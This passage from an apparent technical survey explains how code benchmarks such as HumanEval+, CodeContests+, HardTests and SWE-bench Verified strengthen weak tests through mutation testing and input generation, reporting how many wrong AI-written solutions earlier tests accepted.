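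Defenders of mutation testing can reply that the same test can catch a mutant and a real mistake even if the two look different. This is the coupling effect, and Just and colleagues' finding that 73% of human bugs were coupled to mutants supports it. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing Studies* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction between how a fault looks and how it behaves.

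The reply works best for incomplete fixes. In one case from the sample, SymPy's permutation class referred to itself by name in its own code, so its subclasses produced objects of the original class. The developers corrected this throughout the class, but the agent missed some of the places. Each missed place corresponds to a mutant of the developers' fix with one correction undone. The agent's patch is therefore a combination of simple mutants, and tests that kill each of them would very probably reject it.

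Mutants can also reproduce some boundary-case faults in AI-written code. For example, an agent's patch to Sphinx, a documentation tool, turned `A[()]` into `A[]`, which isn't valid Python, because it didn't check for an empty tuple. Removing this check from the developers' fix produces a mutant with the same fault.

Coupling to mutants is more doubtful for the logic errors, which make up almost half the sample. Yu, Cao and colleagues' categories describe causes, so they don't show how many of the 100 mistakes are coupled to mutants. No published study appears to measure this for a large set of wrong solutions by agents. Just and colleagues' method would work here too. A researcher could check whether the test that rejects each patch also kills a mutant of the reference solution that survived the official tests.

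### Mutants written by language models

A language model could have written the extra permission check, so mutants written by one might be closer to agents' mistakes. The best evidence so far compares such mutants with bugs made by humans. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 851 Java bugs, 605 from open-source projects and 246 from programming contests. The researchers created mutants of each fixed program and checked whether the tests that expose the original bug also killed the mutants.

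They compared the rule-based tools PIT and Major with LLMorpheus, BugFarm and LLMut, which use language models. BugFarm has a small model choose lines for a larger one to change. LLMut is their own prompt, which includes six examples of real bugs. The figures for all three language-model methods are from runs with DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | Bugs matched by at least one mutant | Mutants killed by a test that exposes the bug | Mutants that fail exactly the tests that expose the bug |
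|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | 40.1% | 23.5% | 10.1% |
| Major | 66.9% | 38.9% | 9.6% |
| BugFarm | 58.9% | 48.0% | 10.0% |
| LLMorpheus | 69.3% | 52.0% | 11.8% |
| LLMut | 91.1% | 50.8% | 11.2% |

LLMut matched far more bugs than the rule-based tools did. The number of mutants doesn't explain this, because PIT created about ten times as many as LLMut. Using a language model isn't enough by itself, because BugFarm also uses one and matched fewer bugs than the rule-based tool Major.

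The first two percentage columns, however, use lenient criteria. A mutant that breaks the whole program can count as a match because it fails every test, including those that expose the bug. The last column is much stricter, and the methods' results there are almost the same. Only about one in nine mutants from the best method behaves like the bug on every available test, compared with one in ten from PIT.

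The open-source bugs may also have been in the models' training data, since they date from 2019 or earlier. The contest bugs are a better check because they are from 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ends. On these, LLMut with GPT-4o matched 208 of the 246 bugs (85%), while Major matched 138 (56%), so memorisation can't explain all of LLMut's advantage.

A model can also look for gaps in a test suite directly. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave five models the problem, the reference solution and the existing tests for tasks in HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. They asked for a subtle bug that would pass those tests, then ran the resulting mutants on much larger test suites for the same tasks. On HumanEval, 87.7% of the mutants passed the original tests but failed the larger suites, compared with 12.2% when the models couldn't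 see the tests and 4.4% for the rule-based tool mutmut. The corresponding MBPP figures were 79.1%, 23.0% and 5.7%.

This finds missing tests efficiently, but it gives little evidence of how often agents make the same mistakes. Kiele and colleagues asked for bugs designed to get past the tests, whereas an agent is normally trying to write a correct program. Almost any suite would score terribly on such mutants.

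### What a score of 90% means

Suppose a test suite kills 90 of the 100 non-equivalent mutants of a reference solution. The suite rejects those 90 particular wrong programs and accepts the other ten. If added tests raise the score to 95% on the same mutants, the new suite rejects five more of them.

A test suite that scores 90% won't necessarily catch 90% of agents' wrong solutions, even if scores correlate perfectly with detection rates. For example, if three suites score 70%, 80% and 90% and catch 30%, 40% and 50% of the wrong solutions, the correlation is 1, but the suite that scores 90% still misses half of them.

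The two percentages differ when mutants and agents' solutions contain different mixes of mistakes. In this invented example, the same suite is good at catching small slips and poor at catching missed requirements:

| Kind of mistake | Share the suite catches | Share of mutants | Share of agents' wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small slip | 99% | 85% | 20% |
| Missed requirement | 40% | 15% | 80% |
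| **Total caught** | | **90%** | **52%** |

The 90% is 0.85 × 99% plus 0.15 × 40%, and the 52% is 0.20 × 99% plus 0.80 × 40%. A suite can also catch a larger share of wrong solutions than of mutants. If most of an agent's wrong solutions crash on ordinary input, a suite with a mutation score of 60% might catch nearly all of them.

Adding more mutants of the same kinds would make the 90% figure more precise but would not bring it closer to the 52%. To estimate the share of wrong solutions a suite catches, a tester needs a sample of programs that agents actually wrote and a more reliable way than the suite itself to tell which are wrong.

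## Adding tests for single functions: HumanEval+ and programming contests

Test augmentation means adding tests to an existing suite so that it rejects more wrong solutions. Liu and colleagues did this for HumanEval with a tool called EvalPlus, which generates new inputs for each task and takes the expected results from the reference solution. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, keeps HumanEval's 164 tasks and their original tests.

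### How EvalPlus generates tests

1. Write seed inputs. ChatGPT receives the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and a request for interesting new ones. Three versions of the prompt produce about 30 inputs per task.
2. Change the inputs. EvalPlus picks an input at random and changes it according to its data type. For example, it adds 1 to a number, or removes, repeats, inserts or replaces an item in a list.
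3. Discard invalid inputs. Each new input must satisfy the function's contract, which consists of assertions such as `assert n > 0`. Valid inputs join the pool, so EvalPlus can change them again. It aims for 1,000 new inputs per task within an hour.
4. Compare the outputs. EvalPlus runs the model's solution and the reference solution on every input. The model's solution fails if any output differs or if it takes much longer than the reference.

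Liu and colleagues call step 2 mutation, but it isn't mutation testing. Mutation testing changes the program, while EvalPlus changes the inputs.

Two changes to a seed input are enough to expose ChatGPT's wrong answer to task 58, which asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. The seed in this example is invented, but the changes follow EvalPlus's rules.

| Step | First list | Second list | Right answer | ChatGPT's function |
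|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | [5, 7, 1] | [7, 1] | [1, 7] | [1, 7] |
| Add 1 to a copy of the 7 and insert it | [5, 7, 8, 1] | [7, 1] | [1, 7] | [1, 7] |
| Add 1 to the 7 in the second list | [5, 7, 8, 1] | [8, 1] | [1, 8] | [8, 1] |

The first change doesn't affect the result, because 8 isn't in both lists yet. EvalPlus keeps the changed input anyway and applies the second change to it.

ChatGPT can write inputs with a required structure, such as palindromes, which random changes to other inputs would rarely produce. But it was too slow and expensive to write all the inputs, so the rest came from randomly changing existing ones, which takes very little computation.

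Contracts guard against false rejections. If a task covers only positive numbers, a correct solution can do anything with −1, so differing from the reference solution on that input isn't a mistake. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks.

### Wrong reference solutions

The comparison in step 4 is only as reliable as the reference solution. Liu and colleagues rewrote all of HumanEval's reference solutions, compared the old and new versions, and found faults in 18 of the originals. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled edge cases such as empty lists, and three were too slow.

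Task 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. The original reference solution lacks brackets in its condition for the four months with 30 days. Python groups `and` before `or`, so it reads the condition like this:

```python
(month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1) or day > 30
```

The last part of the condition applies to all months, so the function rejects the 31st of any month, including valid dates such as 12-31-1999. None of the original tests exposed this error. If EvalPlus had used this function as the reference for that input, it would have failed every correct solution.

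### Results for the models of 2023

HumanEval+ raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. Liu and colleagues ran it on 26 models, and almost every score fell. As a share of the original score, the largest falls were 19.3% for pass@1, 24.9% for pass@10 and 28.9% for pass@100. For example, CodeGen-16B, an open model, fell from 32.9% to 26.8% when it gave one answer per task, a drop of 6.1 percentage points, or 18.5% of its original score.

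GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+. Of its 164 answers, 145 passed the original tests, and 20 of those failed the new ones. About one in seven of its original passes was therefore a false acceptance.

Liu and colleagues also report that two open models overtook ChatGPT. The table shows pass@1 in percent, first for the single most likely answer to each task and then for random samples.

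| Model | HumanEval, one answer | HumanEval+, one answer | HumanEval, samples | HumanEval+, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 62.5 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 | 61.6 | 54.5 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 | 71.6 | 67.0 |

The extra tests clearly lowered the scores, but it is uncertain whether they corrected the ranking of these models. WizardCoder's lead on HumanEval+ is only two tasks when each model gives one answer per task, and the three models rank in the same order on both benchmarks when answers are sampled randomly.

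### Reducing 764 tests to 16

Running hundreds of tests on every sample takes time, so Liu and colleagues also released a version with about 16 tests per task. They treated the selection as a set-cover problem, where the goal is to find the smallest group of tests that together meet every requirement the full suite meets. Finding the exact minimum can take too long, so they used a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the test that meets the most remaining requirements.

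They tried three kinds of requirement:

- Run every branch of the reference solution that the full suite runs.
- Kill every mutant of the reference solution that the full suite kills.
- Reject every wrong sample that the full suite rejects. When evaluating a model, they used only samples from other models.

The one-line reference solution to task 58 has no branches, so any single test meets the branch requirement. Two tests, HumanEval's second and the added [6, 8, 1], kill all five non-equivalent mutants of the reference solution, but they don't catch the solution that keeps repeated elements. If another model had submitted that solution, the third requirement would also keep a test that catches it, such as one with the inputs [2, 2] and [2].

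The next table converts Liu and colleagues' percentages into the number of wrong answers that passed HumanEval's original tests but failed each larger suite.

| Model | Full HumanEval+ | Chosen by branches | Chosen by mutants | Chosen by wrong samples | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| ChatGPT | 16 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| CodeGen-16B | 10 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| StarCoder | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
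| **Tests per task** | **764** | **11** | **11** | **13–14** | **15–16** |

Selecting tests by the wrong samples they caught preserved by far the most of the full test suite's ability to detect wrong answers. Adding the other two requirements caught one more wrong answer by GPT-4 and no additional ones by the other three models.

The mutant column is also evidence on whether planted faults resemble models' mistakes. The tests in that column kill every mutant that the full suite kills, yet they miss more than half of each model's wrong answers. This is a demanding comparison, since the reduced suite may keep only one test for each mutant. But it suggests that benchmark makers who already have wrong solutions from several models should use them to choose tests. This approach depends on models making similar mistakes, so a new model's unusual mistakes could still get past a smaller suite chosen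 this way.

### AlphaCode's false acceptance rates

Programming contests seem well suited to the same approach. Each problem specifies its input format, size limits and time limit, and an online judge runs submissions on hidden tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how DeepMind collected such problems into a dataset called CodeContests. Many came from the contest site Codeforces, which shows only part of any test longer than about 400 characters. The dataset therefore lacked many of the large inputs that expose slow programs.

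From each dataset, the AlphaCode team took 50 problems that a model had apparently solved and checked one passing program per problem by hand to measure the effect of weak tests.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, an earlier collection | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | Not measured |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
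| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

AlphaCode's 30% for HumanEval is about twice GPT-4's rate on HumanEval+, but it comes from a much weaker model that had 200 attempts at each task, which gave wrong programs more chances to pass. For CodeContests, the model had a million attempts per problem. The samples are also small, and the 4% is only two programs.

The team created the extra tests by changing existing inputs, much as EvalPlus does. They increased or decreased numbers and swapped characters, then ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all the outputs matched. They also removed problems from the evaluation sets if too few tests remained, so the fall from 62% to 4% isn't due to the new tests alone.

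Slow programs remained a problem, probably because small changes to a short input rarely produce a long one. Many of these programs would give the right answer eventually, but a contest judge would reject them for exceeding the time or memory limit.

### CodeContests+: programs that write and check inputs

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 67.1% of the generated tests in CodeContests had valid inputs. For instance, a problem might require a graph without cycles, and a random change can easily add a cycle. Agreement between 30 correct solutions doesn't rule out an invalid input, because they may all respond to it in the same way.

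Wang and colleagues used two language-model agents to replace the tests. One agent writes a generator, a program that produces inputs, along with about 20 commands for producing different sizes and special cases. The generator can produce a graph with a million points, which a language model couldn't write out directly. The other agent writes a validator, which checks each input against the problem's rules and reports any violation. The first agent then uses these reports to correct its generator.

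They also had an agent write a checker for each problem, since many problems have more than one right answer. For example, if the task is to put jobs in an order that respects their dependencies, several orders may work. A checker tests whether the submitted order is valid instead of comparing it with a stored one.

CodeContests+ compares its tests with those of CodeContests by running 1.72 million submissions of known correctness, covering 10,166 problems. It counts the problems whose tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. CodeContests+ had nearly twice as many of these problems as CodeContests, and still had over 80% more with only a quarter as many tests per problem.

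In the original CodeContests dataset, more than 4,000 problems had tests that rejected almost every correct submission. This may not be typical of its Codeforces problems. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems and found that the dataset's tests accepted 86% of the correct submissions.

### HardTests: inputs for particular mistakes

HardTests (He et al.), a dataset of 26,600 contest problems, is based on the idea that different kinds of input are needed to expose different mistakes. In one example, a program has to add up the distances from every point in a tree (a branching network with a single root) to the root. A simple program walks the whole path from each point, which is fast on a random tree, where most points are close to the root. But if the tree is a single chain of 100,000 points, the program has to take about five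 billion steps and will probably run out of time.

More random trees wouldn't help much. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, explain this with an approximate formula. If the results of different tests have an average correlation of ρ, then n tests are worth about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This number never exceeds 1/ρ. Suppose a test exposes a wrong program 10% of the time on average and ρ is 0.05. Then 100 tests would catch about 83% of wrong programs and 1,000 would catch about 87%, but no number of tests would catch more than 88%.

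HardTests therefore combines four kinds of input:

- Small inputs that a language model writes directly.
- Random inputs across the permitted range.
- For problems with answers such as "yes" and "no", inputs that produce each answer, which replace the random ones.
- Inputs for likely mistakes. The model describes several flawed programs and writes generators for inputs that would make them fail or run too slowly.

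He and colleagues take the expected outputs from up to eight human solutions and accept them if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. They then compared HardTests with CodeContests and TACO, another contest dataset. The table shows what share of the accepted programs were wrong, averaged over four difficulty levels.

| Who wrote the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
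| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model | 39% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 15% | 7% |
| Human programmers | 19% | 22% | 21% |

The same tests can have very different error rates for different models. A weaker model submits more wrong programs for each correct one, so a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. For the small model on the hardest problems, 44% of the programs that HardTests accepted were wrong, compared with 82% for TACO's tests and 89% for CodeContests'.

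HardTests did little to reduce false acceptances of human-written programs. He et al. attribute much of its advantage to catching slow code, which accounts for 30% of the models' wrong programs but only 15% of the human ones. TACO's tests accepted a slightly smaller share of the wrong human programs than HardTests did, but they also rejected 19% of the correct ones, compared with 7% for HardTests.

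A more recent approach starts from individual wrong programs. Some contests let competitors "hack" an accepted program by finding an input that makes it fail. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this automatically. On 1,000 problems with ordinary output comparison, the CodeContests+ tests rejected 86% of wrong submissions, and adding the agent's tests raised this to 96%. The tests still accepted about 96% of correct submissions.

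The agent targeted submissions that the earlier tests had wrongly accepted, so its tests may catch a smaller share of new mistakes. When Shi and colleagues used their stricter tests to grade programs written by language models, pass@1 fell by 1.7 to 3.5 points.

### Resubmitting accepted programs to LeetCode

Some audits find very few false acceptances. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gave nine models programs with planted bugs to fix. Some of the problems came from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark based on recent contests. The researchers took 216 patches that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests but differed from the reference solution, and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, which runs its full set of hidden tests. LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 5%.

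Ma and colleagues had got a very different result when they submitted complete solutions by language models to LeetCode. All the solutions had passed LiveCodeBench's tests, but LeetCode found errors in 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

The debugging researchers suggest that their rate is low because a patch starts from a nearly correct program, so a model that changes only a line or two has few chances to introduce a fault that the tests miss. They note that the four rejected patches contained more unnecessary changes on average than the accepted ones, but four patches are too few to establish the explanation. The two studies also used different models, and stronger models may have made fewer mistakes.

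A false acceptance rate measured on code written from scratch may not apply to small repairs, even if the tests come from the same benchmark.

LeetCode's verdicts may also be wrong, since even contest organisers' tests have gaps. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a collection of 1,046 submissions to another contest site that passed the standard tests before users found inputs that made them fail.

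### HumanEval+ in 2026

HumanEval+ is now of little use for ranking the strongest models. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) writes that these models score near the maximum and that the benchmark is likely contaminated, meaning the models have probably seen its tasks or solutions in training. More tests can't fix contamination, because a correct solution recalled from memory will pass any valid test.

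Contamination may also distort comparisons between ways of using the same model. Kadam tested ten techniques for improving code quality. For the two models that did best without them, almost every technique lowered the HumanEval+ score. The largest fall, 9.94 points, came from having the model revise its code in response to warnings from an automatic code checker. On contest problems published after the models' training data ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. Kadam concludes that much of the loss was specific to HumanEval+.

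According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), much of the useful information left in a benchmark like HumanEval+ is in the few tasks that are still hard. Each task is worth 0.6 points, so a one-point gap between two leading models is a difference of only one or two tasks. Reading the failed answers would be more informative than comparing the scores.

A low score still shows that a small or new model can't reliably write short functions. The extra tests are also useful for checking other test suites. If a program passes a weaker HumanEval suite but fails HumanEval+, the input it fails on shows what the weaker suite lacks.

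### Why the method is hard to apply to other code

EvalPlus works well on pure functions, whose output depends only on their arguments and which change nothing else. A test input for such a function is a list of values, so a tool can alter it thousands of times and run the function on each version. A function that saves a user's session, however, may depend on the contents of a database, the program's settings and the current time. A tool would have to generate all of these as part of the input, then check both the returned value and the database. He and colleagues leave such code to future work, although they note that programmers can often rewrite it in an equivalent form without stored state.

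The outputs also have to be easy to compare. Contest problems have exact specifications, yet 25.4% of those in HardTests needed a special check because different outputs could be correct. In ordinary software, two correct programs might word an error message differently or return records in a different order, and somebody has to decide which differences matter.

Finally, the tester needs to know which inputs are valid and needs a reference solution that handles all of them correctly. Contest problems state their input limits and often come with several independent solutions that a tester can compare. A change to a large project usually has only the gold patch as a reference, and the developers may never have written down which inputs are valid. Even HumanEval's short reference functions contained mistakes, so a patch to a large codebase may well contain some too, and tests generated from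 it would then require other solutions to repeat them.

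## Adding tests for changes to whole repositories

Developers write a pull request's tests to confirm a particular fix, so a benchmark that reuses those tests may accept wrong fixes. Several research teams have tried to strengthen such tests by producing wrong patches on purpose, finding which ones pass, and writing tests that reject them.

### Why tests from pull requests are weak graders

Yu, Cao and colleagues, whose tool SWE-ABS adds tests to SWE-bench, distinguish two kinds of weakness in tests. In a coverage gap, the tests never run some of the code that the fix affects. In a semantic blind spot, the tests run the code but don't check enough to detect a mistake in it.

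The original tests for the task django-10973 don't check whether a patch handles passwords that aren't text. The task was to add a new way of passing the database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program. The gold patch puts the password in an environment variable, which can hold only text, so it first converts the password with `str()`. The developers' test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so the result is the same with or without the conversion. Agents submitted 25 patches that lacked the conversion, and all 25 passed. It's debatable whether a patch for this issue has to handle a numeric password, but a coverage report wouldn't have shown that the tests omit this case.

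Li and colleagues examined gaps like this one with a similar tool, PROBE. They created wrong variants of the gold patches in SWE-bench Verified, randomly sampled 77 of the tasks in which a variant passed the tests, and sorted them by why the variant passed.

| Weakness | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of input | 43 | A fix passes several security settings to another program, but the test tries only one configuration |
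| Part of the fix never runs | 15 | A fix supports both a custom method and the default one, but the test uses only the custom one |
| Weak assertions | 13 | A loop should produce page objects, but the test turns them into a list and compares only the contents |
| Missing surroundings | 6 | A test assumes that the environment doesn't already contain a password |

The last example comes from django-10973 too, so that task's test has at least two separate gaps.

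### Turning a wrong patch into a test

SWE-ABS and PROBE differ in many details but share a basic procedure:

1. Change the gold patch so that the program does something wrong that is related to the issue.
2. Run the existing tests on this variant. If a test fails, the suite already rejects the mistake, and the variant needs no further work.
3. If the variant passes, write a test that the gold patch passes and the variant fails.
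4. Check that the new test doesn't depend on incidental features of the gold patch, and add it to the suite.

This is mutation testing, used to write new tests instead of to calculate a score.

Li and colleagues use the task django-11276 as their main example. Django's `escape` function makes text safe to show on a web page by replacing certain characters with codes. After the fix, the code for an apostrophe is `&#x27;` instead of `&#39;`. Another function, `urlize`, turns web addresses into links and has to convert the codes back into characters first. This simplified version deals only with the apostrophe:

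```python
def escape(text):
    return text.replace("'", "&#x27;")          # previously "&#39;"

def urlize(escaped_url):
    return escaped_url.replace("&#x27;", "'")   # previously "&#39;"
```

The gold patch changes both functions. A coding agent called Trae changed only `escape`, so its `urlize` still looked for the old code and left the new one in the address. The patch passed because the developers' tests check only what `escape` returns.

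PROBE found this gap by altering the gold patch's `urlize` and running the original tests, which the altered version passed. In the simplified code, such a variant could return the address unchanged. A language model then wrote a test that uses both functions together, along these lines:

```python
assert urlize(escape("example.com/O'Hara")) == "example.com/O'Hara"
```

The table shows what the three versions return for the name alone.

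| Version | `escape("O'Hara")` | `urlize(escape("O'Hara"))` |
|---|---|---|
| Gold patch | `O&#x27;Hara` | `O'Hara` |
| Variant: `urlize` does nothing | `O&#x27;Hara` | `O&#x27;Hara` |
| Trae's patch | `O&#x27;Hara` | `O&#x27;Hara` |

PROBE could write the test without Trae's patch because the patch and the variant, though their code differs, fail on the same input. A test aimed at one therefore catches the other. Coverage alone would have revealed this gap, because no test ran the changed part of `urlize`. The password task needs a variant without the `str()`.

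### How SWE-ABS works

SWE-ABS has a coverage stage and then a mutation stage, both of which use GPT-5. The coverage stage has three steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the pull request's tests, and writes more tests that cover unusual cases.
2. GPT-5 reviews its own tests for demands that only the gold patch would meet, such as the exact wording of an error message or an order that the issue doesn't require. It loosens these tests, and the gold patch must still pass them.
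3. A coverage tool lists the lines connected to the patch that no test has run, and GPT-5 writes tests for them.

In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, for example, the issue was a misleading error message about missing columns. One of GPT-5's tests required the new message to match a full sentence word for word. The loosened test checks only that the message contains "expected", "found", "first column" and the names of the two columns. But the developers' own test also requires an exact sentence, and a patch still has to pass it, so adding tests can't stop correct patches with different wording from being rejected.

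The mutation stage continues with the improved tests:

1. GPT-5 writes up to two mutants per task. Each has to pass the pull request's tests, and GPT-5 has to explain why the mutant is wrong and why the tests miss it.
2. Three language models judge whether each mutant relates to the issue and whether it behaves exactly like the gold patch. The majority decides.
3. If a wrong mutant passes the tests from the coverage stage, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it, with up to three attempts.
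4. If an equivalent mutant fails, the suite is rejecting correct code. GPT-5 then loosens the tests responsible.

Another Astropy task shows the kind of wrong mutant this can produce. The issue was that Astropy accepted commands in one type of data file only in capitals. The gold patch also accepts "NO", the word that marks missing data, in any mixture of upper and lower case. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". It survives because the tests use only the first two spellings.

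SWE-ABS uses equivalent mutants as stand-ins for alternative correct solutions, but they may be poor ones. In an example from Yu, Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 explained how it had changed the rules for displaying grid lines, although its edit had only removed a comment. The three judges can recognise such cases, and their verdicts matched human labels for 98 of 100 sampled mutants. But a mutant that runs the same code as the gold patch will pass any stable test that the gold patch passes, so it can't reveal that a test is too strict. To find overly strict tests, SWE-ABS would need mutants that solve the issue in a different way.

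### Results on SWE-bench Verified

Yu, Cao and colleagues collected the patches of the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. Of these, 11,041 had passed the original tests, but the tests added by SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The researchers call a task "strengthened" if the added tests rejected at least one patch that had passed, as they did in 251 of the 500 tasks. These tasks averaged almost nine rejected patches each, so different agents' patches often failed on the same task.

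The agents' scores fell by between 10.6 and 18.4 points, with an average of 14.6. The original leader, a version of Trae, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The new leader was live-SWE-agent running Gemini 3 Pro, with 65.4%.

All 30 agents changed rank, but their scores were close together and each task is worth only 0.2 points, so small differences in score could reorder them. The tests from UTBoost, an earlier tool, lowered the same agents' scores by an average of only 0.7 points and still changed the rank of 24. Larger changes in rank are more informative. For example, OpenHands running GPT-5 lost the fewest points and rose from 20th to 11th.

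The 2,184 rejections are valid only if the new tests are fair. The researchers corrected over-strict tests for 53 tasks, but the new tests still reject 1,683 patches when those tasks are excluded.

They also measured how much each stage contributed:

| Tests added to the original suite | Tasks strengthened | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first tests | 190 | 10.34 points |
| Plus the rest of the coverage stage | 198 | 11.30 points |
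| Plus the mutation stage | 251 | 14.56 points |

Most of the effect came from asking GPT-5 for more tests after giving it the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests. That step alone strengthened three quarters of the 251 tasks. Measuring coverage and filling the gaps added only eight tasks. The mutation stage added 53 according to the paper's table, though its text gives 44. It also added more than three times as many points as the coverage step.

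This suggests that missing checks were a bigger problem than code that never ran, at least once GPT-5 had written its first tests. But the mutation stage also gave GPT-5 more time on each task. The experiment didn't compare this with GPT-5 spending the same effort on further tests without mutants, so some of the last gain may come from the extra attempts.

SWE-ABS also works with a model other than GPT-5. On a random 50 tasks, it strengthened 31 with GPT-5 and 31 with the open model GLM-4.7, although scores fell less on average with GLM-4.7 (15.9 points instead of 19.4).

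### Harder tasks with tests that are just as weak

Yu, Cao and colleagues checked whether SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark on which agents score badly, has strict tests. It has 731 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and its reference solutions change an average of 107 lines in four files. The best agent had solved only 45.9% of the tasks.

SWE-ABS used new tests to regrade 13 agents' patches on 150 tasks that at least one agent had passed. The tests rejected at least one previously passing patch in 97 tasks (64.7%) and lowered the agents' scores on the sample by an average of 16.5 points.

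The 64.7% isn't directly comparable with the 50.2% for SWE-bench Verified. The Pro sample left out tasks that no agent had passed, which had no passing patches to reject, but it also had fewer agents and so fewer chances to find a wrong patch that passes. The two benchmarks' tests appear to be about equally weak, and a low score on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that its tests are strong.

The rate also varied by language. SWE-ABS strengthened 49 of 65 Python tasks but only 2 of 11 TypeScript tasks. Eleven tasks are too few to conclude that TypeScript projects have better tests.

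### PROBE: operators, variants and acceptance rules

PROBE looks for weak tests without using any agent's patch. It changes only the functions that the gold patch modified, or just the modified lines if they lie outside any function. It makes variants in two ways. The first applies 32 mutation operators from existing Python tools, trying each operator up to ten times and making one change per variant. The table gives the number of surviving variants from each group of operators.

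| Group | Example of a change | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions and logic | A condition becomes `False` | 109 |
| Arithmetic and values | A number or text constant changes | 67 |
| Loops | A loop runs only once | 14 |
| Exceptions | `raise` becomes `pass` | 9 |
| Return values | `return x` becomes `return None` | 7 |
| Structure | A decorator disappears | 3 |
| Data access | `d[k]` becomes `d.get(k)` | 0 |

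Replacing a condition with `False` accounted for 55 of the surviving mutants. In each, the program could never enter a certain branch, and no test failed.

For the other variants, PROBE prompts GPT-5 mini for ten plausible mistakes per task. It also gives the model the existing tests, so the mistakes can target behaviour that those tests don't check. PROBE then removes duplicates, changes to comments or log messages, and variants that a language model classifies as equivalent to the gold patch.

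Operators, which make single, mechanical changes, produced mutants that survived the developers' tests in only 50 of the 500 tasks. The model, which could read those tests, produced survivors in 380. Together, the two methods found survivors in 385 tasks, or 77%.

PROBE then has the model write tests against the survivors and keeps a test only if it meets all of these rules:

- The gold patch passes it.
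- At least one surviving variant fails it.
- Rewritten versions of the gold patch pass it. The rewriting renames variables, swaps the two sides of a comparison or turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop, for example, without changing what the program does.
- A language model judges that the test checks required behaviour and not a detail of the gold patch.

The rewriting can expose a test that depends on the name of an internal function, but not one that requires an unnecessary behaviour, such as a particular limit on the length of some output, because every rewritten version has the same limit. Only the model's judgement guards against tests of that kind.

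PROBE generated 1,316 candidate tests for 236 tasks. The checks for over-strictness removed 23% of them, leaving 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. The other 174 tasks with surviving variants ended up without tests, because their candidates either never reached these checks or failed them. Some of those variants may be equivalent to the gold patch, so the 77% figure may overstate the share of tasks with a real gap.

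In the 211 tasks, the original tests ran an average of only 40.8% of the lines in the code that PROBE examined, and the added tests raised this to 51.6%. The added tests averaged 5.2 assertions per task, compared with 2.3 in the developers' tests.

Li and colleagues regraded the ten highest-ranked agents whose patches were public. The new tests rejected 329 patches that had previously passed, and the agents' scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 points. Tests based on model-written variants caught 317 of the 329, so the operators added only 12. Two further runs of the test generation rejected 353 and 312 patches, so the total doesn't vary much between runs.

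The researchers also read 66 of the rejected patches to see what the new tests had added:

- In 36 cases, it was a more revealing input. For a task in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the original inputs gave the same result whether the program rounded a number or cut off its decimals.
- In 27 cases, the new test followed the result through several functions, as in the `urlize` example.
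- In three cases, the new test changed the program's state first. One Django fix worked on a fresh database query, and the new test ran the query before using it to delete records.

### LoLBench: mutating the requirements

A patch with small changes may not resemble a large feature with a part missing, so *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the written requirements. LoLBench has 100 tasks from 29 large projects, including Kubernetes and the main implementation of Python. Each task gives the agent an enhancement proposal, the document in which a project's community describes a planned feature. The proposals average about 5,000 words, and the pull requests that implemented them changed an average of about 5,500 lines.

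The team altered one section of a proposal at a time and had a language model change the reference solution to match. Each resulting mutant had to pass all the pass-to-pass tests and come with a record of the requirement it breaks and a situation in which it behaves differently from the reference solution. Language models and human experts then reviewed the mutants, and 1,688 remained.

| Change to the proposal | Mutants | What the mutant gets wrong |
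|---|---|---|
| Remove or reverse a section | 158 | Lacks a whole capability |
| Alter a requirement | 1,205 | Uses a wrong default, limit or error, for example |
| Alter the structure or flow | 325 | Still calls the old code, for example |

The 1,480 original fail-to-pass tests killed 1,031 mutants, a score of 61.08%. Coding agents then wrote 622 tests targeting the surviving mutants and another 132 to raise coverage in tasks where the tests ran less than half of the new code. The enlarged suites killed 1,620 mutants, or 95.97%, and average line coverage rose from 60.1% to 78.5%.

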